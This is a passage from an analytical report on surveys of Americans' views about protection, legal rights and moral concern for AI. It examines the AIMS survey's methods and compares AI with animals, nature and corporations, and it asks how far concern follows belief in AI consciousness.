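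The statements about sentient AI have no such partners. All fifteen statements in the AIMS indices of treatment and activism favour the AI, so a habit of agreeing raises both scores. There is a limit to how much of the support it can explain. People who agree with everything must also have agreed with the least popular statement, the one calling AI welfare one of the world's most important social issues, and only about a quarter of all respondents did so in 2021. But a much smaller group would still matter. Suppose that one in ten of the people with an opinion agreed with everything. Without them, support for legal rights for sentient AI in 2023 would fall from 37.7% to

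$$\frac{37.7-10}{90}\approx 31\%$$

### What happens to "no opinion"

AIMS leaves people with no opinion out of its agreement figures. If 320 of 1,000 people agree with a statement, 480 disagree and 200 have no opinion, support is 32% of everyone polled. The AIMS method divides 320 by 800 instead, which gives 40%.

The real numbers for legal rights are close to the invented ones. In 2021, about 32% of the whole sample favoured legal rights and 54% opposed them. Counting the undecided lowers the share in favour, but opponents outnumber supporters either way.

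Leaving out people with no opinion matters more when support is near half. In 2023, 52.0% of people with an opinion thought that governments and companies should fund research to protect sentient AIs. If 18% of all respondents had no opinion, the 2021 average for this group of statements, then about 43% agreed and 39% disagreed. On that estimate, more Americans agreed than disagreed, but fewer than half agreed.

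Percentages from the same survey can be based on different groups of respondents. The supplement reports 69.5% support for a ban on AI sentience among people with an opinion, but 69.1% support for a six-month pause among all respondents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If 15% of respondents had no opinion on the ban, its support among all respondents would be about 59%, ten points below support for the pause.

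Pauketat and colleagues keep undecided people in their indices and score them as neutral, because dropping them would shrink the sample and could bias the results if undecided people differ from everyone else. The same argument applies to percentages. It isn't wrong to calculate them either with or without undecided people, but readers need both figures, or one figure and the share of undecided people so they can work out the other.

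### Several ideas in one question

When a poll question combines several ideas, respondents can't accept only some of them. *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, apparently for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One question offered a choice between two long statements. The first was that AI should increase human freedom, that AI systems "should not get legal rights like people", that they must be trustworthy and accountable, that people should have strong rights over their data, and that AI should not trick or pressure its users. The second was that innovation should be the default and that regulation should wait for clear evidence of harm. Voters preferred the first by 73% to 13%, with 14% not sure.

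The 73% figure does not measure opposition to AI rights, because the rival statement did not mention them. A voter who favoured both data protection and AI rights had no suitable answer. The poll contained five other pairs of statements in the same style, on subjects such as monopolies, children and legal liability, and between 69% and 80% chose the cautious statement each time. Voters would probably have given much the same answer without the clause about AI rights.

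The same voters later judged a statement that AI systems must not have legal personhood, and that nobody should design them so that they "would deserve personhood". Of these voters, 59% strongly agreed, 11% somewhat agreed, 17% were not sure and 13% disagreed. This is much better evidence that most voters oppose personhood for AI, although the statement still combines two claims. Some people accept the second but reject the first, because they think that nobody should build an AI that deserves personhood, but that the law should recognise its personhood if someone did.

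Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, increases support on the AIMS statement, which proposes legal rights, and opposition on the personhood statement, which rejects them. This probably explains a little of the difference between the 37.7% of AIMS respondents who supported rights and the 16% of voters, excluding those who were unsure, who disagreed with the personhood statement. AIMS also specified that the AI was sentient, which probably matters more.

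The poll tested how carefully people were answering by including one statement twice, that AI companies must describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly. Near the start of a list of 34 statements, 83% agreed with it and 1% strongly disagreed. Near the end, 76% agreed and 8% strongly disagreed. Few voters are likely to oppose such honesty strongly, so some respondents had probably tired of the list and were clicking without reading, even though the pollsters weighted the answers by whether respondents passed attention checks.

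The personhood statement came late in the list, and 9% strongly disagreed with it, about the same share as for the sentence on honesty. Much of the apparent support for AI personhood may therefore be noise.

Voters also saw pairs of principles and chose the one they supported more, so they could not agree with everything. The principle opposing AI personhood won 48% of the time, placing it in the middle of the 33 principles. Human control of AI ranked first, at 70%. Opposition to AI personhood is widespread, but voters cared more about some of the other principles.

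### What respondents picture

When a survey statement refers to "robots/AIs", each respondent decides which kind to imagine. The choice matters because people feel much more concern for a digital copy of a brain than for a video game character.

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. Only 61% of adults gave an answer in one of the seven most common categories.

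AIMS keeps its wording fixed so that it can measure change, but the meaning of the words can still change. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, more respondents may have pictured a robot when asked about AIs. Pew found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. If most people now think of chatbots, the statement that physically damaging AIs is wrong has become odd, since a chatbot has no body to damage. Companies do routinely reprogram chatbots, however. Some of the change that AIMS records, or fails to record, may come from people picturing a different kind of AI.

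Specifying that the AI is sentient helps respondents understand which property matters, but they still don't know whether it is a household robot or a program running on thousands of servers at once. These two cases raise different questions about what protection would involve.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents have probably never thought about what people owe to AI before taking a survey on it, and some of them choose "no opinion" when they can. In 2021 Pauketat and colleagues found that on average 17% chose it for statements about the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 4% for statements about animals and 5% for the environment.

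The share of people without a settled view is almost certainly larger than the share who chose "no opinion". In the same wave, only 34.8% thought that AI could ever be sentient, and the other 65.2% said no or were not sure. Even if everyone who chose "no opinion" on a typical treatment statement came from that 65.2%, about 48% of the sample still gave an opinion on how to treat a being they doubted could exist. People can reasonably have views about imaginary cases, but these respondents had only a few seconds to imagine one, and small cues in the question could have shaped what they imagined.

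Pauketat and her co-authors suggest that people who thought sentient AI was impossible may have tried to give a reasonable answer anyway, and may support protecting sentient AI in principle without supporting AI rights in general.

Researchers can measure how readily people answer without knowledge. The 2023 supplement included invented names, such as "Talos Systems", in its questions about which AI companies and systems respondents had heard of. Anyone who claimed to have heard of an invented name was guessing or misremembering. Moral views are harder to test this way because there is no false answer to catch. The best substitute is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. If many change sides without having learned anything new, their first answers were passing reactions.

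### Pollsters with a stake

Several of the organisations that publish polls on AI also campaign on it. Four months after the open letter it had coordinated, the Future of Life Institute (2023) said that the public favoured a pause by five to one and urged the government to acquire the power to impose one. That ratio does not show how many people are undecided, because it would be the same with 75% in support and 15% opposed as with 50% and 10%.

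The ratio between opposing answers can also differ between versions of a question, even when the majority's share is the same. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a question by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates tighter regulation. In both, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI, but 8% preferred to speed it up in one version and 15% in the other. The ratio was nine to one in the first case and about five to one in the second.

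AIMS also asked about the pace of AI development, and included "fine" as an answer. Only 49% said the pace was too fast, while 30% said it was fine, 19% were unsure and 2.5% said it was too slow. Some people who would choose "slow down" over "speed up" are evidently fine with the present pace.

The Sentience Institute has interests of its own. It studies how people come to include new beings in the moral circle, and its reports discuss which policies advocates for sentient AI might win support for. It also registered its predictions in advance and published its questions and data, so outsiders can check its work and run their own analyses. The results of *AI Principles* include the full text of every question, so readers can see that the 73% measures something else. But they don't name a polling firm, and only the initials in the file name link them to the Future of Life Institute.

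### What a sound question would need

Pauketat and her co-authors say they left terms such as "moral circle" undefined to keep the survey easy to answer online and to avoid imposing their own concepts on respondents. In the supplement, they left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined for the second reason. They use "public opinion" to mean only the opinions that people state.

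Defining a term in a survey question can push respondents toward one answer. A paragraph of explanation can also change their minds, as Lima and colleagues showed when they had people read about companies and rivers with legal rights. But if a term is left undefined, respondents use their own definitions, and researchers don't learn what those are. Survey questions would be better if they used plain wording and described a specific situation.

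For instance, a pollster could write: "Suppose scientists agreed that a certain chatbot could feel pain. Should the law stop people from causing it pain for no good reason, or should people be free to treat it as they like?" Respondents could also answer "I haven't thought about this enough to say". The question covers one kind of AI and one policy, and it tells respondents to assume the AI can feel pain. Neither of the two main answers is a plain yes, so the wording doesn't pull people who tend to agree toward one side. However, the question is hypothetical, and the AIMS team avoided hypotheticals because their meaning may drift over time. This hardly matters for a single poll but is a drawback in a trend survey, although the meaning of "AI" drifts too.

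The pollster should also test the wording, by giving random halves of the sample different versions. One half might read about a chatbot and the other about a household robot, or one might see the answers in reverse order. This takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions when opinion is near an even split, each version needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

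respondents, or more than 3,100 in all. Splitting a typical AIMS sample of 1,100 in two would reliably reveal only differences of eight points or more. Pollsters who can't afford the larger sample can still publish the exact wording, the order of the questions and the share of people who had no opinion.

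## Where AI ranks beside animals, nature, companies and people

Support for protecting AI is easier to interpret alongside the same people's support for protecting animals, rivers, companies or strangers. In surveys that make this comparison, sentient AI ranks far below animals and the environment, and about level with companies. The AI systems that people already use rank lower still, below ants.

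### How moral circle scales work

Early studies of the moral circle asked people to sort a list of beings into two groups. Simon Laham's checklist, which appears in Sentience Institute's *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, tells people to select the entities they "feel morally obligated to show concern for". Laham's *Expanding the moral circle* (2009) found that people who chose which entities to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who chose which to include, perhaps because they left the entities they were unsure about in the default group.

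A checklist also treats moral concern as all or nothing. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, introduced a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Respondents place 30 entities in four zones, each worth a number of points:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that deserve the highest concern and whose treatment the respondent feels personally responsible for.
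- The outer circle (2 points) is for entities that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- The fringes (1 point) are for entities that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation.
- Everything else goes outside the boundary (0 points), where moral concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The points add up to a score between 0 and 90. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk averaged 44.2, or about 1.5 points per entity, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle.

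The total shows how far a person's concern extends overall but not whom it covers. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and the other twenty outside scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty on the fringes. To see where a particular entity ranks, researchers have to look at its average score. In Crimston and colleagues' study, whose list included no AI, family and friends came first, followed by other groups of humans, animals classed as highly sentient, the environment, less sentient animals, plants and, last, villains.

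### Adding machines to the list

Later studies added robots and AI, which ended up near the edge of the moral circle or outside it. In *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) found that people put "artificial intelligence" and "robots" on the fringes, further out than apple trees and murderers. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), who summarize this finding in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, also report that a team led by Joshua Rottman got a similar result for a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car.

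Ladak and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 26 entities, 14 of them real AI systems, with 975 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each respondent saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 randomly chosen entities, and rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a score for moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

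An adult human averaged 95.4 and a rock 11.7. The 14 AIs ranged from 18.4 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 35.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy that comforts its owners. All of them scored below an ant, a river and a corporation. Respondents read descriptions of what each system does and were not asked to suppose that it feels anything, so the scores show how they see AI now, not how they would rank a machine that could suffer.

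Other researchers have built scales for machines alone, such as Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman's measure of the perceived moral patiency of social robots. Kate Mays and colleagues (2025) studied robot rights and responsibilities, and Dreksler and colleagues cite the results as consistent with their own. A scale that covers only robots can distinguish between robots or between kinds of concern, but it can't show whether people would rank any robot above an ant.

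### Legal protection for nine groups

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, by Martínez and Winter, has the fullest comparison of attitudes to legal protection. They recruited 1,069 American adults through Prolific and kept the 1,061 who correctly solved a simple multiplication problem. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should. One group was AI described as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

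On a later screen, respondents judged which groups include at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and which should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. The table combines "accept" and "lean towards" answers as a percentage of all respondents, including those who answered "it depends" or similar.

| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes "persons" | Should be able to sue |
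|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| People of the next 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| People outside the country | 38.6 | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| People of the far future | 24.9 | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
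| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI came second to last for protection and last for both personhood and the right to sue. About a third of respondents would grant it personhood, and about a third the right to sue, close to the 32% of the whole AIMS sample who favoured legal rights for sentient AI in 2021. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to accept that it could be a person, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the right to sue.

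Respondents treated legal protection and the right to sue as separate matters. They wanted the law to protect corporations far less than they thought it did, yet two-thirds would let corporations sue. The pattern was reversed for people in the far future, perhaps because someone who doesn't exist yet can't go to court. Support for a right to sue seems to depend partly on what is practical, so a low figure for AI doesn't only reflect views about its moral worth.

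The average rating of 50 for AI also conceals a lot of disagreement. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 48.18 to 51.90, and multiplying the standard error it implies by the square root of the sample size gives the typical spread of individual answers:

$$\frac{51.90-48.18}{2\times1.96}\times\sqrt{1061}\approx 31$$

Respondents agreed that the law should protect people in their own country but had no shared view on sentient AI. Ratings for people in the country had a standard deviation of about 13, compared with about 29 if respondents had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random.

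Martínez and Winter suggest that people may see AI as "even more neglected than other neglected groups", because the ratio of desired to current protection was higher for AI than for nearly every other group. The ranking changes if neglect is measured as the difference in points. Respondents wanted 26 more points of protection for AI, compared with 44 for the environment and 38 for far-future people, and only unions and corporations had a smaller gap. Ratios exaggerate differences when the starting figure is low, since a respondent who rates current protection at 1 and desired protection at 20 wants a twentyfold increase.

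The starting figure of 24 is doubtful because legal systems gave AI almost no protection. An accurate rating would have been close to 0, which would make the gap 50 points, the largest for any group. These ratings therefore can't show which group people consider most neglected.

The study also compares the public with law professors. In one survey of more than 500 professors at leading US law schools, just over 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. In another, covering the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI sue. That is close to the public's 35%, which Martínez and Winter take as a sign that ordinary people's intuitions fit the law. But the match may be a coincidence, because the professors were judging what existing law allows, while the public was saying who should have the right to sue.

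Martínez and Winter's strongest argument is that people don't consider the capacity to feel enough for legal rights. Respondents were told that the AI could feel pleasure and pain, and they still ranked it 35 points below the environment, most of which feels nothing. The capacity to feel may matter to people, though, because they also protect nature for the humans who depend on it, and some respondents may not have believed that a machine could suffer.

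### Protection for its own sake

Dreksler and colleagues ruled out some of those other motives by asking whether society should protect the welfare of six groups "for their own sake". They defined welfare as a group's rights, interests or well-being. The answers come from 765 members of the public and 520 AI researchers.

| Group | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
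|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Animals | 91% | 3% | 91% | 3% |
| The environment | 91% | 4% | 90% | 4% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 29% | 47% | 28% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 32% | 46% | 30% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 53% | 12% | 71% |

Support for protecting AI with subjective experience was less than half the support for protecting animals, and close to the support for protecting businesses. The gap with animals is only partly due to people who took no side, who made up a quarter of the public on AI with subjective experience and about 5% on animals. Among those who did take a side, 57% wanted to protect the AI and 97% wanted to protect animals.

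Sentient AI ranked just above corporations in Martínez and Winter's study and just below businesses here, so it is safest to treat the two as level. People may have different reasons for protecting each. Few people think a company can suffer, and those who want to protect companies may be thinking of jobs and property, even when asked about protecting them "for their own sake".

### Which kinds of AI people care about most

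People also feel more concern for some kinds of AI than for others. On a scale from 1 to 5, average concern for the eleven types in the 2023 AIMS data ranged from 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains to 2.46 for AI video game characters, according to Anthis and colleagues. Human-like robots were near the top, followed by digital copies of animals and animal-like robots.

Some AIs in the middle of the ranking are too close to separate. Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference among animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots and exact digital copies of animals, or between cleaning robots and virtual avatars. The type of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. When the same respondents judged whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment belong in the moral circle, which of the three they were judging accounted for about 25%. The comparison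 is rough because the two questions used different scales, but people seem to care much less about the type of AI than about whether something is an AI at all.

People appear to have some concern for AIs that resemble humans or animals. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a described AI at once and estimates the effect of each. Features from both dimensions of humanness tested increased moral consideration. The real systems that Ladak and colleagues studied fit this fairly well. Jennie and the humanoid robot Sophia scored highest, and ChatGPT and two other chatbots ranked below them but above Siri and Alexa.

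Respondents gave AI systems much less moral concern for being good at planning. They rated Cicero and AlphaZero, which play strategy games, highest on planning and self-control but below the chatbots on moral patiency. They also considered a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but gave it less moral concern than an ant.

### What a ranking adds to a percentage

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 44.6% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle, but animals and the environment scored significantly higher. Many of those who agreed must therefore have meant something weaker than equal membership for AIs.

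Rankings also reduce the problem of acquiescence. Someone who agrees with everything, or always moves the slider to the right, raises every entity's score without changing the order. Laham's framing effect should matter less too. The AIMS statement is about inclusion, and asking people whom they would exclude instead might well produce a figure above 44.6%, but it would probably raise the figure for animals as well.

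However, an entity's rank depends on what else is on the list. Sentient AI would have ranked last for legal protection if Martínez and Winter had not included corporations. A low rank is also weak evidence of which policies people would accept. Someone who cares less about sentient AI than about any animal can still want a law against torturing it, just as someone who ranks chickens below chimpanzees can support laws on how farmers treat chickens.

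### Whether concern for AI competes with other concerns

These scales let respondents rate one being higher without rating another lower. They could put every entity in the inner circle or rate every group at 100, so the results can't show what people would give up for AI.

Crimston and colleagues' data contain a partial test. If everyone had the same fixed amount of concern to share out, people who placed one entity further in would have to place others further out, and the average correlation between placements would be slightly negative. Instead, the 30 placements had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers move together) of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about

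$$\frac{0.92}{30-29\times0.92}\approx 0.28$$

People who cared more about one entity tended to care more about the others. Some may just have been inclined to choose the inner zones, and an average can hide pairs where people who cared more about one entity cared less about the other. But Crimston and colleagues also found that people with higher scores volunteered more and were more willing to sacrifice their own lives for others, including animals and plants, so the scores reflect more than how people tend to answer surveys.

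Concern may spread from one being to another, which Manoli and Pauketat call moral spillover. Their examples include children who extend their moral consideration of a living dog to a robot dog, though kindness to the robot takes nothing away from the living dog. Laham found a similar effect among humans. People who had been deciding whom to exclude from the moral circle later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment.

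AI and other causes are more likely to compete for money, laboratory time or lawmakers' attention. Pollsters could test for this by asking respondents to divide 100 points among causes such as global poverty, farmed animals and the climate, and adding sentient AI to the list for a random half of the sample. Comparing the two halves would show which causes lost points to AI.

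## How far moral concern follows belief in AI consciousness

People show less moral concern for today's AI systems than for ants, and most doubt that these systems feel anything. The obvious explanation is that people care about a being to the extent that they think it can suffer. Gray, Young and Waytz made a general version of this idea the title of a 2012 paper, *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, which Anthis and colleagues quote to explain why beliefs about AI minds matter.

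Among the public as a whole, believing that an AI can feel is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral concern about it. Telling people that an AI can feel raises their concern, by a moderate amount on most questions, but a sizeable minority would still leave such an AI unprotected. Many other people object to mistreating AIs without believing that any current AI feels.

### What the word "sentient" adds

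Ten AIMS statements came in two versions, and the table shows how many percentage points higher agreement was with the version that specified "sentient" AIs.

| Statement (shortened) | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 18.9 | 14.5 to 23.3 |
| Torturing them is wrong | 15.7 | 11.6 to 19.9 |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 15.5 | 11.2 to 19.8 |
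| They deserve respect | 15.4 | 11.1 to 19.7 |
| Welfare standards should protect them | 14.6 | 10.2 to 19.0 |
| Legal rights | 10.9 | 6.7 to 14.9 |
| Institutions should fund research that protects them | 10.2 | 5.8 to 14.7 |
| They belong in the moral circle | 8.4 | 4.0 to 12.7 |
| I would consider joining a demonstration for them | 6.3 | 2.1 to 10.5 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 2.8 | −1.8 to 7.3 |

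Mentioning sentience raised support by about 12 points on average. (The figure for research funding is the difference between the two published percentages; the paper gives 9.8.) The effect was largest for judgments about what a person may do to an AI and smallest for political action on the AI's behalf. That makes sense, since learning that a machine can suffer is a better reason to stop mistreating it than to campaign for it. Support for the campaign statement barely changed from the 53.0% it had without any mention of sentience, perhaps because "exploitation" sounds wrong whoever the victim is.

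These gains may be overstated. The statements about AIs in general appeared in the risk-focused supplement, which had a separate sample and whose other questions may have made people less sympathetic. But one statement, that the welfare of AIs is one of the world's most important social issues, never mentioned sentience and was worded the same way throughout. In the supplement, 29.8% agreed with it, compared with 30.3% in the 2021 main wave, and the 2023 main wave showed no significant change from 2021. So the supplement doesn't seem to have reduced sympathy much, and the word "sentient" probably explains most of the gains.

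Dreksler and colleagues asked the same people whether society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience and of AI without it. Among the public, 43% favoured protection in the first case and 22% in the second, so at least a fifth favoured it only if the AI had experiences. The gap was larger among AI researchers. They may find it easier to imagine a capable AI that feels nothing, since they were less likely than the public to think that skilled tasks require subjective experience. Listing the two cases together probably widened the gap in both groups.

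Even so, 32% of the public disagreed with protecting an AI that had subjective experience. Some of them may believe that a being matters less morally if it is made of silicon rather than living tissue, a view researchers call substratism. Others may have been thinking of the danger or the cost.

### How sure people need to be

Some survey questions tell people to assume that an AI is sentient, but in practice the public will not have proof that a machine can feel. Dreksler and colleagues therefore asked how confident people would need to be that an AI has subjective experience before they would give it "at least some moral consideration". They had explained this to mean that the AI matters for its own sake, though not necessarily as much as a human does.

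The public's median answer was 67%, and the middle half of answers ran from 40% to 83%. AI researchers gave a median of 65%. The exact numbers are somewhat suspect because the slider had verbal labels, with "moderately confident" at 65% according to the paper. Many respondents may have chosen that label rather than a precise number.

A threshold of two in three is higher than some specialists propose. Dreksler and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough reason to take precautions. The threshold is also far above the public's estimates for AI at the time, since three-quarters put the chance that any AI had subjective experience at 25% or less. So by their own standards, most respondents had no reason to give any existing system moral consideration. Even the median forecast for 2100 fell short of the threshold, but that forecast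 was about whether such a system will exist anywhere, and people might be much surer about a particular machine once they had met it.

The spread of answers may matter more than the median. A quarter of the public would extend some consideration at 40% confidence or less, and another quarter would want at least 83%. Two people with the same beliefs about a chatbot could therefore disagree about whether its treatment matters. This alone will loosen the connection that surveys find between belief in AI feelings and concern for AI, even if everyone reasons carefully.

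### What makes harming an AI seem worse

People are not always good at explaining their moral judgments, so some researchers infer the reasons from people's choices. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,163 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw beings described by the same seven of eleven features throughout, and the researchers randomly varied how strongly each being had each feature.

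The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the weight of each by comparing how often people chose beings with and without it. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often people chose a being with each feature, compared with a being that had it "not at all".

| The being... | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
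| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid being damaged | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Participants chose one being from each pair, so the average being was chosen half the time. If the three levels of emotional expression came up equally often, a gain of 22.1 points means that participants chose a being that expressed no emotion in about 39% of its comparisons, one that expressed some in 49%, and one that expressed a lot in 61%.

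The other three features were body, intelligence and purpose. A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body, and a robot-like body added 6.6. Using intelligence to a great extent added 8.4 points over using it somewhat. Being made for companionship added 8 to 12 points compared with being made for entertainment, business or scientific experiments.

Moral concern does not seem to depend only on signs of feeling. Expressing emotions had a large effect, statistically level with acting on moral judgments, but avoiding damage, the feature closest to a reaction to pain, had only about half as much. Apart from a human-like body, the other features that had more effect than avoiding damage all concern how the AI treats people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and so grant it consideration only if it shows good intentions.

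This reading is plausible and fits the public's fear of AI, but it runs against Gray and Wegner's typecasting theory, which holds that people see moral agents as less vulnerable to harm. Participants may instead have taken moral judgment as a sign that the AI has feelings. In a study summarised by Ladak and colleagues, Swiderska and Küster found that people credited robots with more capacity for experience when the robots had benevolent intentions. Good behaviour would then increase concern partly by making the AI seem able to feel. The conjoint study can't separate these explanations because the researchers deliberately described behaviour ("expresses emotions") rather than inner states, to avoid putting off people who think machines can't have any.

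People's stated views on which features matter are also only a rough guide to what affects their judgments. In a pretest, a separate group rated the importance of 24 features for moral consideration. Cooperation came first, moral judgment second, language fourth and recognising emotions eighth. In the experiment, however, recognising emotions had a bigger effect than language.

The experiment is limited because participants had to choose a being from each pair, even if they thought harming either would be fine. The weights therefore show which AIs people would rather spare, but reveal little about how many people care about AIs at all. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half cited features that made the being seem more human.

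Studies in which people are told outright that a robot has feelings come closer to testing the hypothesis. Nijssen and her co-authors gave people moral dilemmas in 2019 and, as Ladak and colleagues report, found them less willing to sacrifice entities described as experiencing emotions. A dilemma is a tougher test than an agree–disagree statement, because sparing the robot means someone or something else loses. In another study that Ladak and colleagues review, Lee and co-authors found a pattern close to what the hypothesis predicts. People gave robots more moral consideration when the robots were described as able to feel, whereas describing them as able to think and reflect made no difference.

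But Nijssen and her co-authors also found that people were less willing to sacrifice human-looking robots than mechanical ones. In the conjoint experiment, a human-like body mattered a lot even though participants had several other clues about the being's mind. Ladak and colleagues think this may reflect a bias towards things that look like us, similar to favouring members of one's own group. Describing a robot as emotional makes it seem both more like a person and more able to suffer, and these studies can't fully separate the effects of the two.

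### Doubt about even the most human-like AI

If moral concern for AI depends partly on believing that it can feel, it matters how readily people would believe this. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) asked people to imagine interacting with future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. Across one main and four supplementary experiments, with 3,455 participants in all, people on average thought that even the most advanced of these systems would be about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

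Ratings rose in several conditions:

- Experts endorsed the claim that the system was conscious.
- The participant formed an emotional connection with it during the imagined interaction.
- The system was an exact digital copy of a human brain.
- It had a physical body.
- It had gradually changed from a human into an AI, keeping its memories and other psychological traits.

The gradual change had the largest effect, which suggests that continuity with someone who certainly had feelings matters to many people. The brain copy is defined as reproducing the structure that makes people conscious, so anyone who still doubts that it feels anything must think that consciousness depends on something the copy leaves out, such as living tissue or an unbroken life history.

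The features that make an AI seem conscious overlap considerably with those that raise moral concern. AIMS respondents showed the most concern for exact digital copies of human brains, and in the conjoint experiment a human-like body made harming an AI seem worse. Both features also raise perceived consciousness. This pattern would appear if belief in consciousness produced the concern, but also if resemblance to humans produced both separately.

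The comparison with an ant is based on an average rating that few participants may have given. Many rated the more advanced systems very low, while others rated them very high. Ladak and Caviola expect public views to diverge sharply as AI becomes more human-like. If moral concern follows belief in AI consciousness even loosely, people will also divide over whether to protect AI.

### Whether concern and perceived feeling move together

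Anthis and colleagues describe a systematic review by Harris and Anthis, which found that moral concern for AIs tends to increase when people perceive them as having a mind, autonomy or a human-like appearance, or as responding verbally to harm.

If moral concern follows how much people think AIs have feelings, ratings of concern for named types of AI should rise and fall with ratings of feeling. The AIMS averages are a rough test of this, and both rose slightly between 2021 and 2023. The average rating of current AIs for having feelings, for example, went from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100.

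The pattern did not last. By late 2024 the average mind rating had fallen from about 48.6 back to its 2021 level, but moral concern had barely changed. The eleven ratings averaged 2.95 out of 5 in 2023, and the moral concern score for the comparable 2024 sample was 2.94. The changes are small, so this is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't suggest a close link between mind ratings and moral concern.

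People also seem to have seen less feeling in language models than in other AIs without caring noticeably less about them. Respondents to the 2023 supplement rated language models at 31.9 for having feelings, while the main sample rated AIs in general at 36.5. Yet average concern for "complex language algorithms" was 2.90, only slightly below the average for all eleven types.

### Concern without belief in AI feelings

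The strongest evidence that moral concern does not closely follow belief in AI consciousness comes from two AIMS results. In the 2023 supplement, 60.7% of people with an opinion agreed that torturing AIs is wrong. The statement did not mention sentience. About a fifth of Americans thought that at least one existing AI was sentient. If 17% of respondents had no opinion on torture, a typical figure for such statements in 2021, then about half of all respondents objected to it. Even if everyone who believed in AI sentience was among them, roughly three in ten adults objected to torturing AIs without believing that any current AI is sentient.

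Part of this may come from the word "torture", which normally implies a victim who suffers, so respondents may have imagined suffering to make sense of the statement. Physically damaging AIs without their consent is a less loaded idea, and 46.2% thought it wrong, still more than twice the share who believed current AIs are sentient.

One explanation is precaution, meaning that people who aren't sure whether AIs feel would rather not risk hurting them. In the 2023 main wave, 39.0% were not sure whether any current AI was sentient. Suppose that "not sure" means about 50% confidence. Judging by Dreksler and colleagues' thresholds, between a quarter and a half of people would give an AI some consideration at that level. Adding them to the 18.8% who said yes gives

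$$18.8+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 39.0\approx 29\quad\text{to}\quad 18.8+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 39.0\approx 38$$

per cent of the public, well short of half. But the AIMS definition also covers future AIs, and 38.2% thought that AI could one day be sentient, with another 38.0% unsure. The same calculation then gives 48% to 57%, which is enough. So precaution could account for the whole gap if respondents had future machines in mind, and only for part of it if they were thinking of the ones they know. The calculation mixes two surveys and guesses at what "not sure" means, so it shows only what is possible.

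Another explanation is concern for human character, since cruelty to robots may spread to people, as Kate Darling argues. But Dreksler and colleagues' question limits how much this can explain. Its wording, "for their own sake", should rule out that motive if respondents read it closely, yet 29% of those who took a side still favoured protecting AI without subjective experience. That is about half the 60.7% who condemned torture in AIMS. Comparing the two questions is risky, but a drop of that size leaves plenty of room for motives that aren't about the AI itself.

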